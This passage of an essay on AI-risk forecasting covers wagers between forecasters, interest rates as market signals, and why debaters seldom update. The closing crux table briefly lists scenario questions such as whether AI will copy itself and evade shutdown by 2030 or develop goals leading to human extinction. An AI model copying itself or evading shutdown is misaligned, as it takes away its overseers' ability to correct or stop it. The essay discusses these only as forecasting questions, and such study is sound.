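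Christiano said the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a surprise there was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded, profitable fields, the question he and Yudkowsky had argued about. He was also uneasy about making the extreme forecast himself, and would have preferred Yudkowsky to make the surprising prediction.

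Yudkowsky didn't publish a comparable list of updates. He commented that they had settled on the Olympiad only after he had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. One was world output doubling within four years before the world ends, and another was somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano was still happy to bet on growth, but, as before, Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect the $10 trillion model until after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI.

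Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano spelled out his conditions in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on the prediction market site Manifold. He would give no partial credit, the AI would have four and a half hours for each day's three problems, and nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems. He also addressed an ambiguity in the original exchange, where Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025". If an AI could attempt the 2025 problems at any time that year, Christiano would have given it about a 10% chance.

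Rules like these can decide the result. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), pointed out that a student who might not win a bronze medal under normal conditions could reliably win gold under easier ones, such as having several days for each problem or a team leader who submits only the best of six attempts. Mowshowitz also reports that in July 2025, language models from Google and OpenAI each solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Olympiad graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medalists mark its own.

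Manifold's traders had put the chance at 45% shortly beforehand. The market resolved to "yes", and a commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reports that Christiano confirmed it. Yudkowsky won narrowly. Christiano was right about the hardest problem. He had considered it the better test because some Olympiad problems that are hard for people are nearly mechanical for a computer. He had said that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his mind in the same direction, but less. By his own rule, his probability of a hard takeoff should have ended up between 30% and 50%.

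Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a further reason for a small update. The five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved, so the contest had little chance of revealing a new ability. However, OpenAI said its model was general-purpose and that its staff had done very little Olympiad-specific work, whereas Christiano had mainly expected a traditional theorem prover to threaten his forecast. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems, and the unsolved sixth problem was one of those.

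Another person had bet Michael Vassar $500 that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2026. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, Vassar asks how to turn winning such bets "into people actually updating". Christiano's method of writing down his updates in advance is about the best answer anyone has offered, but it requires people to remember what the bet was for. When the result came in, one reader said they had lost track of which models the disagreement came from.

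### Benchmarks and exams

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on AI forecasting, published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they offered even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur by the end of 2025. They also offered three-to-one odds on a version running to the end of 2029. The milestones included a score above 80% on MMLU, an Olympiad gold medal, a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, and a robot that washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed without breaking any.

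Two people accepted the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, at least two years before the deadline. Because two milestones were enough to decide the bet, they could lose on written tests alone, regardless of progress on the milestones involving cars and dishes. Their loss is good evidence that they had underestimated language models, but weaker evidence that AGI would arrive soon, as the people they were challenging expected.

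By January 2023 Barnett was betting on the other side. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) explains that ChatGPT had just got a D on his labor economics midterm. Caplan thought that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised, and saw no reason to expect better of AI. Barnett bet him $500, paid upfront, that by January 30, 2029 an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok.

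GPT-4 came out two months later. A reader gave it the same midterm, and it scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) writes that "base rates have clearly failed me". He had expected perhaps an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each exam has an even chance of an A, independently of the others, an AI gets at least five A's out of six 11% of the time (7 cases out of 64), which would give Caplan an 89% chance of winning. After seeing GPT-4's answers, he put his chance at 10 to 15% and thought he would need luck. He didn't concede, and the bet still has two years to run.

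### Bets on the economy

Exam scores may not measure anything useful, as a reader of Caplan's first post complained, so several newer bets use economic data. Caplan describes one in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in twenty years would take growth of about 7% a year.

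Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad, so under the contract he would win after either a boom or a disaster that halved output. The terms deliberately leave out what causes the change. The contract also counts production by AI systems in outer space that official statistics leave out. The dividing line is 16.7%. Caplan decides who wins, a role he calls humbling.

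The largest bet of 2026, agreed on X in August, is also about growth (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked a total of $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any time before the end of 2033. At these stakes, both sides would break even on average if the chance of that happening were 20%.

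A good contract takes a lot of work to write, as the terms of this one show. The bettors measure the 15% growth from the highest level that output had reached at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They count only human beings in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. If the first estimate falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for a later, more reliable one. The side that expected fast growth has not had to set money aside, because the contract relies on everyone's reputation.

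Despite this care, the bet won't settle whether AI is dangerous. Participants in the 2023 project couldn't agree on whether explosive growth would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky, who expected little economic change before a catastrophe, could reasonably have bet on Moll's side while disagreeing with him on nearly every important question.

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a bet that the US economy would still look normal on February 14, 2029. He preferred to bet on economic measures because people can keep arguing about whether something is AGI. The Manifold market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists his conditions, all of which must hold for him to win. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 must be in the labor force. Traders gave him a 61% chance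 of winning if Alexander had accepted.

Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, also gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but doesn't share his skepticism about AI. Kling thinks deBoer was rash to bet that no occupational category would lose half its jobs. If the categories are narrow enough, deBoer could lose because some small occupation shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. A person's odds on the bet therefore may not match their view of whether deBoer is right about AI.

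### How to bet on the end of the world

A pessimist can't collect on a bet after human extinction, so the optimist has to pay first, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) describes the best-known such bet. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in early 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030.

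Suppose Yudkowsky could otherwise earn 2% a year after inflation. Over the thirteen years from 2017 to 2030, $100 would grow to 100 × 1.02¹³, or about $129. If p is his probability of catastrophe, he expects to repay 200 × (1 − p). He breaks even when this equals 129, so p is about 35%. The break-even probability depends heavily on the interest rate. It would be 50% if money earned nothing, and about zero at 5.5%, because $100 would then double by 2030.

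This calculation assumes that Yudkowsky spends the $100 while it is still useful. If he set aside enough money to repay the debt, he would gain nothing from being right.

Caplan's side of the contract reveals much less about his beliefs. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, a catastrophe would make those savings as worthless as the loan. Lending is therefore better for him at any probability of catastrophe, provided that Yudkowsky repays and other investments earn less than 5.5%. Caplan regards the contract as primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level. Its terms limit only the borrower's probability of catastrophe, whereas the odds of an ordinary bet limit both people's probabilities.

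Even the limit that the bet implies for Yudkowsky's probability of catastrophe is loose. He required Caplan's announcement to mention that Yudkowsky was trying to save the world by exploiting Caplan's perfect betting record. That was at least partly a joke, and with $100 at stake, he may have accepted the bet just for the joke.

This contract does describe a scenario, since Yudkowsky wins only if AI outside human control has ended the world and no biological humans are left on the Earth's surface. Caplan wins if AI takes power but leaves people alive, or if a person deliberately uses an obedient AI to end the world. The second condition separates misuse from misalignment, but this doesn't affect payment in practice because nobody would be left to collect in either case.

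Two later contracts have the same structure. In 2024 Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, as part of a bet with Greg Colbourn, one of its supporters. Grilo sets out the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation to Grilo or an organization he chooses. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million.

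In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announces that Colbourn has also accepted the terms of the 2017 bet, this time for $250 against $500. The table assumes that the borrower could otherwise earn 2% a year, and all repayments rise with inflation.

| Lender and borrower | Paid in advance | Due if the world survives | Borrower's break-even probability | Lender's yearly return if repaid |
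|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in January 2030 | 35% | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 after December 2027 | 46% | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in January 2030 | 46% | about 20% |

All three debts are still open. The newer contracts require a higher probability of catastrophe for the borrower to break even, because the borrower has the money for less than four years. Colbourn thought he had roughly an even chance of never having to repay Grilo, so on his own estimates that deal was close to break-even.

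Caplan thinks the new bet is a much better deal for him than the old one, but he recognizes that people worried about AI should think the opposite, since the technology has advanced faster than most people expected. GPT-4 surprised him, and he lost confidence in a claim about exams, but he still scoffs at the idea of extinction from AI. This suggests that the exam was never a crux for him on that question.

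### Default, cheaper loans and small stakes

The lender in a catastrophe bet has to worry that the borrower will default. Someone who expects the world to end within four years has little reason to protect their reputation or set money aside for repayment. A commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* argued that such a person would be irrational to accept a bet in good faith. Colbourn answered that he thought the world was maybe 60% doomed, and that destroying trust for a short-term gain was the attitude that had created the danger.

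Colbourn also looked for ways to guarantee payment. He had heard that a contract using his house as security probably couldn't be enforced. An escrow agent would have to be trustworthy and would tie up the money, and automated contracts in cryptocurrency require far more collateral than the loan is worth. Grilo instead allowed for default in his calculation. He expected stocks to return 5% a year after inflation, so he needed to receive only about 60% of the repayment on average, and he expected about 90%. He was therefore judging Colbourn's honesty and finances much more than the probability of extinction.

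Another objection is that a pessimist who wants money now should take out a loan. Zach Stein-Perlman calculated that Colbourn could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and repay about €15,000 four years later, much less than the €20,000 plus inflation he could owe under the bet. If so, the bet isn't his best deal, whatever he believes about AI. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no steady income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and might become more expensive. But he agreed that his main motive was to show how serious he was.

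That answer explains his choice but makes the odds less informative. If part of the payoff is publicity, Colbourn might accept the bet even if his own probability were well below 46%. Another commenter thought it slightly bad for people to make losing bets for publicity and present them as tests of belief. Colbourn disputed that he was losing money, since he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. He also believed that €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than twice that amount in 2028.

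Small stakes cause a similar problem, because a person can afford to lose $100 for fun or attention. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000, and others on the forum were willing to bet large sums against him, but they couldn't agree on how to guarantee repayment. He would also have preferred to bet against somebody who considered worry about AI risk nonsense, but most of the offers came from people who took the risk seriously and thought it was smaller or further off than he did.

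Long deadlines discourage milestone bets too, since few people want to tie up money for years. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed replacing one long contract with a series of two-year contracts, so that bettors could collect or pay as the evidence changed. This doesn't work well for a sudden catastrophe, which might give no warning in the two years before it happened.

The terms of a bet can also fail to capture what the bettors disagree about. Caplan won a bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020 because Britain left a month after the deadline. In the discussion of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, a commenter says that the crash criteria can no longer be met because OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are already too high. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone who still thinks a crash is fairly likely says that most customers might keep paying for subscriptions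 even if investment slumped. If so, revenue is a poor test of whether the market has crashed. Better terms help, but bettors usually notice what is missing from them only after something unexpected happens.

### Interest rates as a market forecast

Caplan's remark about interest rates suggests a way to infer the beliefs of people who never bet on AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains that people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them, and so do people who expect to die soon. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

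In the textbook version, the real interest rate is roughly r = ρ + γg + δ, where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 1. With 2% growth and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If everyone expects 10% growth, it rises to 11%. If growth stays at 2% but everyone sees a 3.3% chance of extinction each year, it rises to 6.3%. A yearly risk of 3.3% adds up to about 35% over thirteen years, the break-even probability in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky.

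Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In a later academic version, they use inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation from many countries, and recommend watching real rates to forecast AI.

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* replies that an investor can't get rich by correcting the market. A bet on short timelines ties up capital until the investor is dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. Someone who expects AI soon will just spend more, and one person's spending is far too small to move interest rates. This argument resembles the objection to Colbourn's bet. It also weakens the usual reason for trusting market prices, that well-informed traders profit from pricing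 mistakes.

Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. He takes this as a sign that they don't fully believe what they say. Colbourn's trouble with banks suggests that some of them may be unable to borrow that much. Others may want to keep their savings in case they are wrong, which makes sense even for someone who gives catastrophe a 50% chance.

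The link between growth and interest rates is also uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI leads to wonderful new products, a dollar may buy more happiness later than it does now, and people would want to save more. In a paper described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca models AI that automates most labor. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding stocks rises from 6% to more than 20%. In such a world, government bond rates could be low even if everyone expected transformative AI.

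Chow and colleagues argue that long-term interest rates would rise if investors expected AI either to make people rich or to kill them, so even a sharp rise wouldn't show which outcome investors expected.

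## Why participants seldom changed their minds

Participants often changed their minds about particular facts. Christiano doubled his estimate of how far ahead of schedule AlphaZero was, and Caplan admitted that his rule of thumb about new technologies had failed. But hardly anybody changed their mind much about whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. This can look like stubbornness, and a well-known theorem seems to support that explanation.

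### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that two people with the same priors must give an event the same probability once their probabilities for it are common knowledge. A prior is the probability a person assigns before seeing the evidence. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Suppose Ana and Ben are considering a used car, and both start with a 50% estimate that its gearbox is faulty. Ana drives the car and hears a noise that is three times as likely if the gearbox is faulty, so she raises her estimate to 75%. Ben reads a service record that is three times as likely if the gearbox is sound, so he lowers his to 25%. They tell each other only these numbers. Because each knows where the other started, each can work out that the other has seen 3 to 1 evidence, and in which direction. If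 the two pieces of evidence are independent, they cancel, and both people return to 50%. If both had instead reached 75%, they would have gone up to 90% after sharing their estimates, because 3 × 3 gives odds of 9 to 1.

Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson apply this reasoning to ordinary arguments in "Are Disagreements Honest?" In a passage quoted by Econlib, they write that merely knowing another person's opinion provides "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". By this standard, a skeptic who learns that a well-informed researcher puts the risk from AI at 25% has learned something important before hearing any arguments. Hanson still disagreed with Yudkowsky after their 2008 debate.

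Lack of time shouldn't have been the obstacle either. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two ideal reasoners with a common prior can come very close to agreement after a conversation of reasonable length. If the participants in the 2023 project had met the theorem's conditions, eight weeks would probably have been plenty.

### Which conditions fail

The participants could read one another's forecasts and reasons, so they came fairly close to having common knowledge of the numbers, but Rosenberg and colleagues say the two groups started with different priors. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic for practical disagreements in general.

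Different priors can keep two people disagreeing even if both reason perfectly. Suppose one person starts with a 25% probability that AI will cause a catastrophe (odds of 1 to 3) and another starts with 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999). Both agree that some new evidence is three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it is not. The first person moves to even odds, or 50%, and the second to 3 to 999, or about 0.3%. Both have tripled their odds, so the first person's odds are still 333 times the second's. To reach even the 25% where the first person started, the second would have needed evidence 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not.

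But saying that participants had different priors mostly leaves their disagreement unexplained. The forecasts they brought to the project in April 2023 already reflected years of reading and argument, so an explanation must also show why people who had read much of the same material started so far apart.

Even a common prior might not have brought the groups to agreement. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. Two of them are that both people commonly know which prior they share and that they commonly know each updates on it in the standard way. The second clearly failed in 2023, because each group doubted the other's reasoning. Blake, a skeptic, thought the concerned group spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". If Ana thinks Ben can't read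 a service record, she learns very little about the gearbox from his 25%.

### How much change a person can expect

Small changes can also be what a rational person should expect. A consistent forecaster who gives an event a 0.1% chance can't think they are more than 10% likely to later raise that forecast to 1%, because today's forecast has to equal the average of their possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is.

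If a person's forecast is p, they can give at most a p/q chance to later reaching a higher forecast q. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 0.4% chance to ever agreeing with someone at 25%. A longer discussion doesn't raise this limit, because the same limit would apply if the person stopped as soon as they reached q.

If all eleven skeptics had started at 0.1%, their own forecasts would have implied that, on average, at most 1.1 of them would ever reach 1%. The lack of much change over eight weeks is therefore weak evidence that they were closed-minded.

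The limit restricts the concerned group much less. Someone at 25% could, without contradicting themselves, expect a 75% chance of falling to 1%, as long as they would otherwise rise to 97%. So the limit can't explain why the concerned group's median stayed so far above the skeptics'.

The limit doesn't justify the skeptics' starting point either, since it applies equally to someone who chose 0.1% for bad reasons. It also restricts only how far people should expect to move, not how far they should move if something surprising happens. If AI is very dangerous, the skeptics will probably see a lot of evidence they had thought unlikely, and they should then move much further than they expected.

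### A shortage of new evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants got little new evidence about AI's future from talking to each other and reading comments online. Most of the relevant facts were already public, and no one could yet know the outcome in 2100.

Scientists in adversarial collaborations can usually get new results, yet only about a third of the 29 scholars in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reported some change in views. One scholar's team changed its mind after discovering that its choice of analysis had caused part of the conflict with the rival model. Another said the results weren't statistically significant in either direction, so nobody had changed their mind. New data seldom made anyone abandon a theory. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but added that the results hadn't warranted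 it, since they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

Adversaries may also have to compromise on what they test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment by proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test for which every theory has a prediction may concern something peripheral to all of them. The organizers of the 2023 project had a similar problem. They needed events that might happen by 2030 and that both groups could forecast, but many of the skeptics' reasons for doubt had little to do with anything that might happen by then.

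People can change their minds about emotionally charged subjects when shown good evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites earlier research in which an AI system offered people evidence tailored to them, which substantially and durably reduced their belief in conspiracy theories. The paper reports that such dialogues also work when people think the AI is human. But conspiracy theories are mostly about past or present events, which have left documents and witnesses. Nobody has comparable evidence about how humanity will fare with superhuman AI.

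People can also learn from an argument that contains no new facts, because unlike the ideal reasoners in Aumann's theorem, they don't already know everything that follows from what they know. In 2023 one skeptic raised their forecast a hundredfold after noticing that it was inconsistent with their other beliefs. The shortage of evidence can therefore explain the result only if participants also heard few arguments that were new to them. That is plausible for skeptics who had already spent up to four months in the 2022 tournament and then read a long series of essays. It is less certain for the concerned group, which had no comparable preparation in the skeptics' arguments.

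### Trust in theory and the default outcome

The two groups disagreed about what counts as evidence. The skeptics doubted that anyone could forecast the future with a theoretical argument with many steps. Blake suspected that people had worked out their scenarios carefully, but that "reality usually overwhelms theory". Gus, another skeptic, had followed the arguments about instrumental convergence and doubted that the two groups would ever settle the matter. He said he had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be very wary of them.

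Wesley, who was concerned about AI risk, denied that the argument was convoluted. In his view, people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. Gus thought a more detailed version of this argument would just have been a longer thought experiment. Wesley, in turn, thought the skeptics' repeated warnings that forecasting is hard didn't show which step was wrong.

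Each group also knew that its own way of reasoning sometimes fails. The concerned group knew that many people had predicted enormous changes from technologies that turned out to matter little, and the skeptics knew that great changes sometimes come quickly. They disagreed about which failure was more likely with AI. Ngo and Yudkowsky had much the same problem in 2021 when they discussed the evidence for expected utility theory.

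The two groups also differed on which outcome would require a long chain of events. The skeptics listed everything that would have to happen for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities, while the concerned group did the same with everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Teshi, from the concerned group, called the skeptics' approach "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure". In the survey at the end of the project, Yael, also from the concerned group, summed up the skeptics' view as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and the concerned group's as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". Three skeptics named the long chain needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the other group.

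An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose extinction requires five steps, and a skeptic gives each a 25% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. A concerned forecaster thinks survival requires three safeguards to work, and gives each a 90% chance if the earlier ones have worked. The chance that all three work is 0.9³, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% risk of extinction. Neither person used an extreme number, but their estimates of the risk are close to the two groups' medians at the start of the project.

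Both people are describing the same future, though, so each should get the same total by either method. To keep a risk of 0.1%, the skeptic has to give each of the three safeguards about a 99.97% chance of working. If the five steps are the only way to extinction, the concerned forecaster has to give each one about a 77% chance of happening. If either person finds their converted numbers absurd, their own view is inconsistent. If both accept theirs, they disagree about the steps and can argue about those instead of about which outcome is the default.

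The conversion is harder in practice because there may be many routes to extinction. A skeptic who calculates the probability of only one will get too low a total. A concerned forecaster can get too high a total by treating every safeguard as necessary when any one might be enough. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was that AI would kill a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that people would go on surviving alongside something smarter than themselves.

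### Distrust, reputation and loyalty

Each group cared much more about whether its own experts would change their minds than about whether the other group's would. Experts changing their minds would probably reflect convincing new evidence, but Rosenberg and colleagues can't rule out that people also follow their peers.

Ignoring the other side's experts can be rational. A skeptic might think that safety researchers would put the risk at 25% whether or not AI was dangerous, because people who find the arguments unconvincing don't go into the field. If so, a researcher's estimate of 25% is no evidence of danger. A concerned researcher could similarly think that superforecasters would give a tiny probability to any unprecedented disaster. But both then have a reason to ignore the people most likely to notice their mistakes.

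Reputation may matter too. Someone who has defended a position in public for fifteen years has a lot to lose by abandoning it. A safety researcher who came to think the risk was 0.1% might also have to reconsider their career and would disappoint many of their friends. These pressures are probably strongest in published dialogues, where readers can see who changed their mind.

Social pressures against changing one's mind were weaker in the 2023 project, because the report hides the participants' names. The participants still met on video calls and argued in a forum as members of two groups, which may have encouraged some loyalty. But at least one participant, Blake, didn't feel that he belonged to a camp. He objected to calling the other side "risk-concerned", since he also considered himself concerned about the risk.

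The clearest sign of bias comes from the scientific collaborations. None of the 29 scholars in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* said the results favored their opponent's view more than their own, and five thought their opponent should have changed their view more. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, so scholars who lost badly may have given up earlier or declined to take part. Even so, if the scholars had judged the results without bias, at least a few would probably have said the other side did better.

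### Whether long arguments are worth having

Soares has argued that hashing out long-standing disagreements is low-value. He moderated the first debates between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and his own exchange with Karnofsky ended with the two still far apart on nearly the same question. People have usually already tried the easy ways of resolving a disagreement that has lasted for years.

The 2021 conversations can fairly be criticized for skipping structured methods such as double crux, since they were mostly free-form. But the 2023 project had moderators, paired calls and a systematic search for cruxes, and its participants didn't change their minds much either. The added structure was useful for describing the disagreement, but it doesn't seem to have been what participants needed in order to agree.

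A better reply is that readers may change their views even when the speakers don't. Shah took no part in the second debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, but reading it moved him somewhat toward expecting a fast takeoff. Some more recent evidence about audiences comes from Soares. In March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

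In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 people's answers to the same survey before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. How much people's answers changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

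| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger shift can't be explained by their having more room to rise. Outside news may have caused the change in 2023, but it is unlikely to have done so here because the event lasted only about an hour. We would expect this pattern if people move when they first hear an argument and stop once they have absorbed it. But newcomers may also move more because they have never committed to a view, or because a confident speaker impresses them more easily. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

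The results also call for caution because the survey had no control group and the audience had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title. Some people may have felt they were expected to give a higher number afterwards, although their answers were anonymous. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just learned a lot may have underestimated how much they had known before. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

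An audience can also move away from the truth. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* describes a survey of about 570 people. When they saw only arguments for AI risk, they raised their estimates by 1.3% on average. When they also saw counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. A public debate may well change minds, but the direction seems to depend partly on which arguments people hear.

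### What a single probability can hide

Some of the disagreement may come from asking for one number. Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2026) uses the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of the sides, one with a star and two blank, so you might say that the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But you have evidence of a star on only one side in six, so the strength of the evidence, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance about the unseen sides.

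Lohn proposes describing an expert's view of AI risk with three numbers that add up to one: the evidence for catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. A probability of 25% could then mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, or it could mean 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, because in both cases a quarter of the evidence is for catastrophe. A policymaker would probably want to know which the expert meant.

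The same method can make the two groups from 2023 look much more alike. Suppose a concerned forecaster and a skeptic are both 99% ignorant. Of the remaining 1%, the concerned forecaster assigns 0.25% to catastrophe and 0.75% against it, while the skeptic assigns 0.001% and 0.999%. Their probabilities of catastrophe are 25% and 0.1%, but both consider catastrophe about 99% plausible and would admit that they know almost nothing.

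This might explain why their numbers differ so much, but it makes the stability of those numbers harder to explain. If the skeptic found a further 1% of evidence for catastrophe, the two kinds of evidence would be almost equal, and the skeptic's probability would jump from 0.1% to about 50%. People who knew that little should have had very unstable forecasts. The skeptics' forecasts hardly moved, so either they thought they knew a good deal more than this, or they counted almost nothing in eight weeks of discussion as evidence. Several participants called their own numbers very rough, but most of them seem to have held the assumptions behind those numbers quite firmly.

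### Telling the explanations apart

If participants seldom changed their minds only because they lacked evidence, new evidence should have moved them, whereas loyalty to a group would have made them resist anything that favored the other side. Barnett conceded his bet against short timelines more than two years early and then began betting on fast progress. Three members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts when governments and the public began to take AI risk seriously, even though this brought them closer to the skeptics. Lack of evidence explains these cases better than loyalty does. The large change in the *AI 2027* team's timelines is less informative, because METR's findings supported what the team had already been arguing.

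Caplan's reaction to GPT-4 doesn't show whether he had good independent reasons for still scoffing at the idea that AI could cause extinction, or would have scoffed whatever AI did.

Participants in the 2023 project probably seldom changed their minds because they started from very different assumptions and heard little that could have overturned those assumptions. Misunderstanding seems less important, since each group could summarize most of the other's arguments. It is much harder to say where the assumptions came from. Someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments will often also expect the world to change slowly, treat survival as the default and doubt experts who rely on theory. These attitudes tended to occur together among the 22 participants, whom the organizers had chosen because they disagreed, so the project can't show which attitude produced the others.

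Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why the groups reason so differently, but mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible causes. Forecasting experience can't fully explain the difference, because several members of the concerned group also had strong public records on short-range questions.

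## Whether the cruxes were about scenarios of catastrophe

Some of the assumptions behind the disagreements were about how AI would cause a catastrophe, while others would have led the same people to disagree about almost any forecast. The table groups the main cruxes from every format under the five headings.

| Heading | Crux | Where it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Is the bottleneck in AI safety technical, or a matter of oversight? | Ngo and Pace's double crux, 2018 |
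| Scenario | Does intelligence depend on a few general insights or on many specific skills? | Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 |
| Scenario | Can AI do much of the work on alignment before it becomes dangerous? | Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021; Karnofsky and Soares, 2023 |
| Scenario | Will progress be smooth or abrupt? | Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021 |
| Scenario | Could a very capable AI gain power before most people had adopted it? | The 2025 exchange |
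| Scenario | Will AI systems commonly develop goals that lead to human extinction? | The 2023 collaboration |
| Scenario | Will killing everyone remain difficult? | The 2023 collaboration |
| Scenario | Will AI be able to copy itself and evade shutdown by 2030? | The 2023 collaboration |
| Timing | How soon will AI far surpass people at everything? | The 2023 collaboration |
| Timing | How far do skills learned in training transfer to other work? | Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2023 |
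| Timing | Will AI win Olympiad gold by 2025? | Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet |
| Timing | Will US output per person grow 15% in a year before 2034? | MacAskill and Moll's bet |
| Response | Will developers fix faults properly as they appear? | The AI Impacts interviews, 2019 |
| Response | Will companies and governments respond well enough to the danger? | The 2021 dialogues; the 2023 collaboration |
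| Evidence | Must a theory make successful predictions in advance? | Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021 |
| Evidence | Can a theoretical argument with many steps support a forecast? | The 2023 collaboration |
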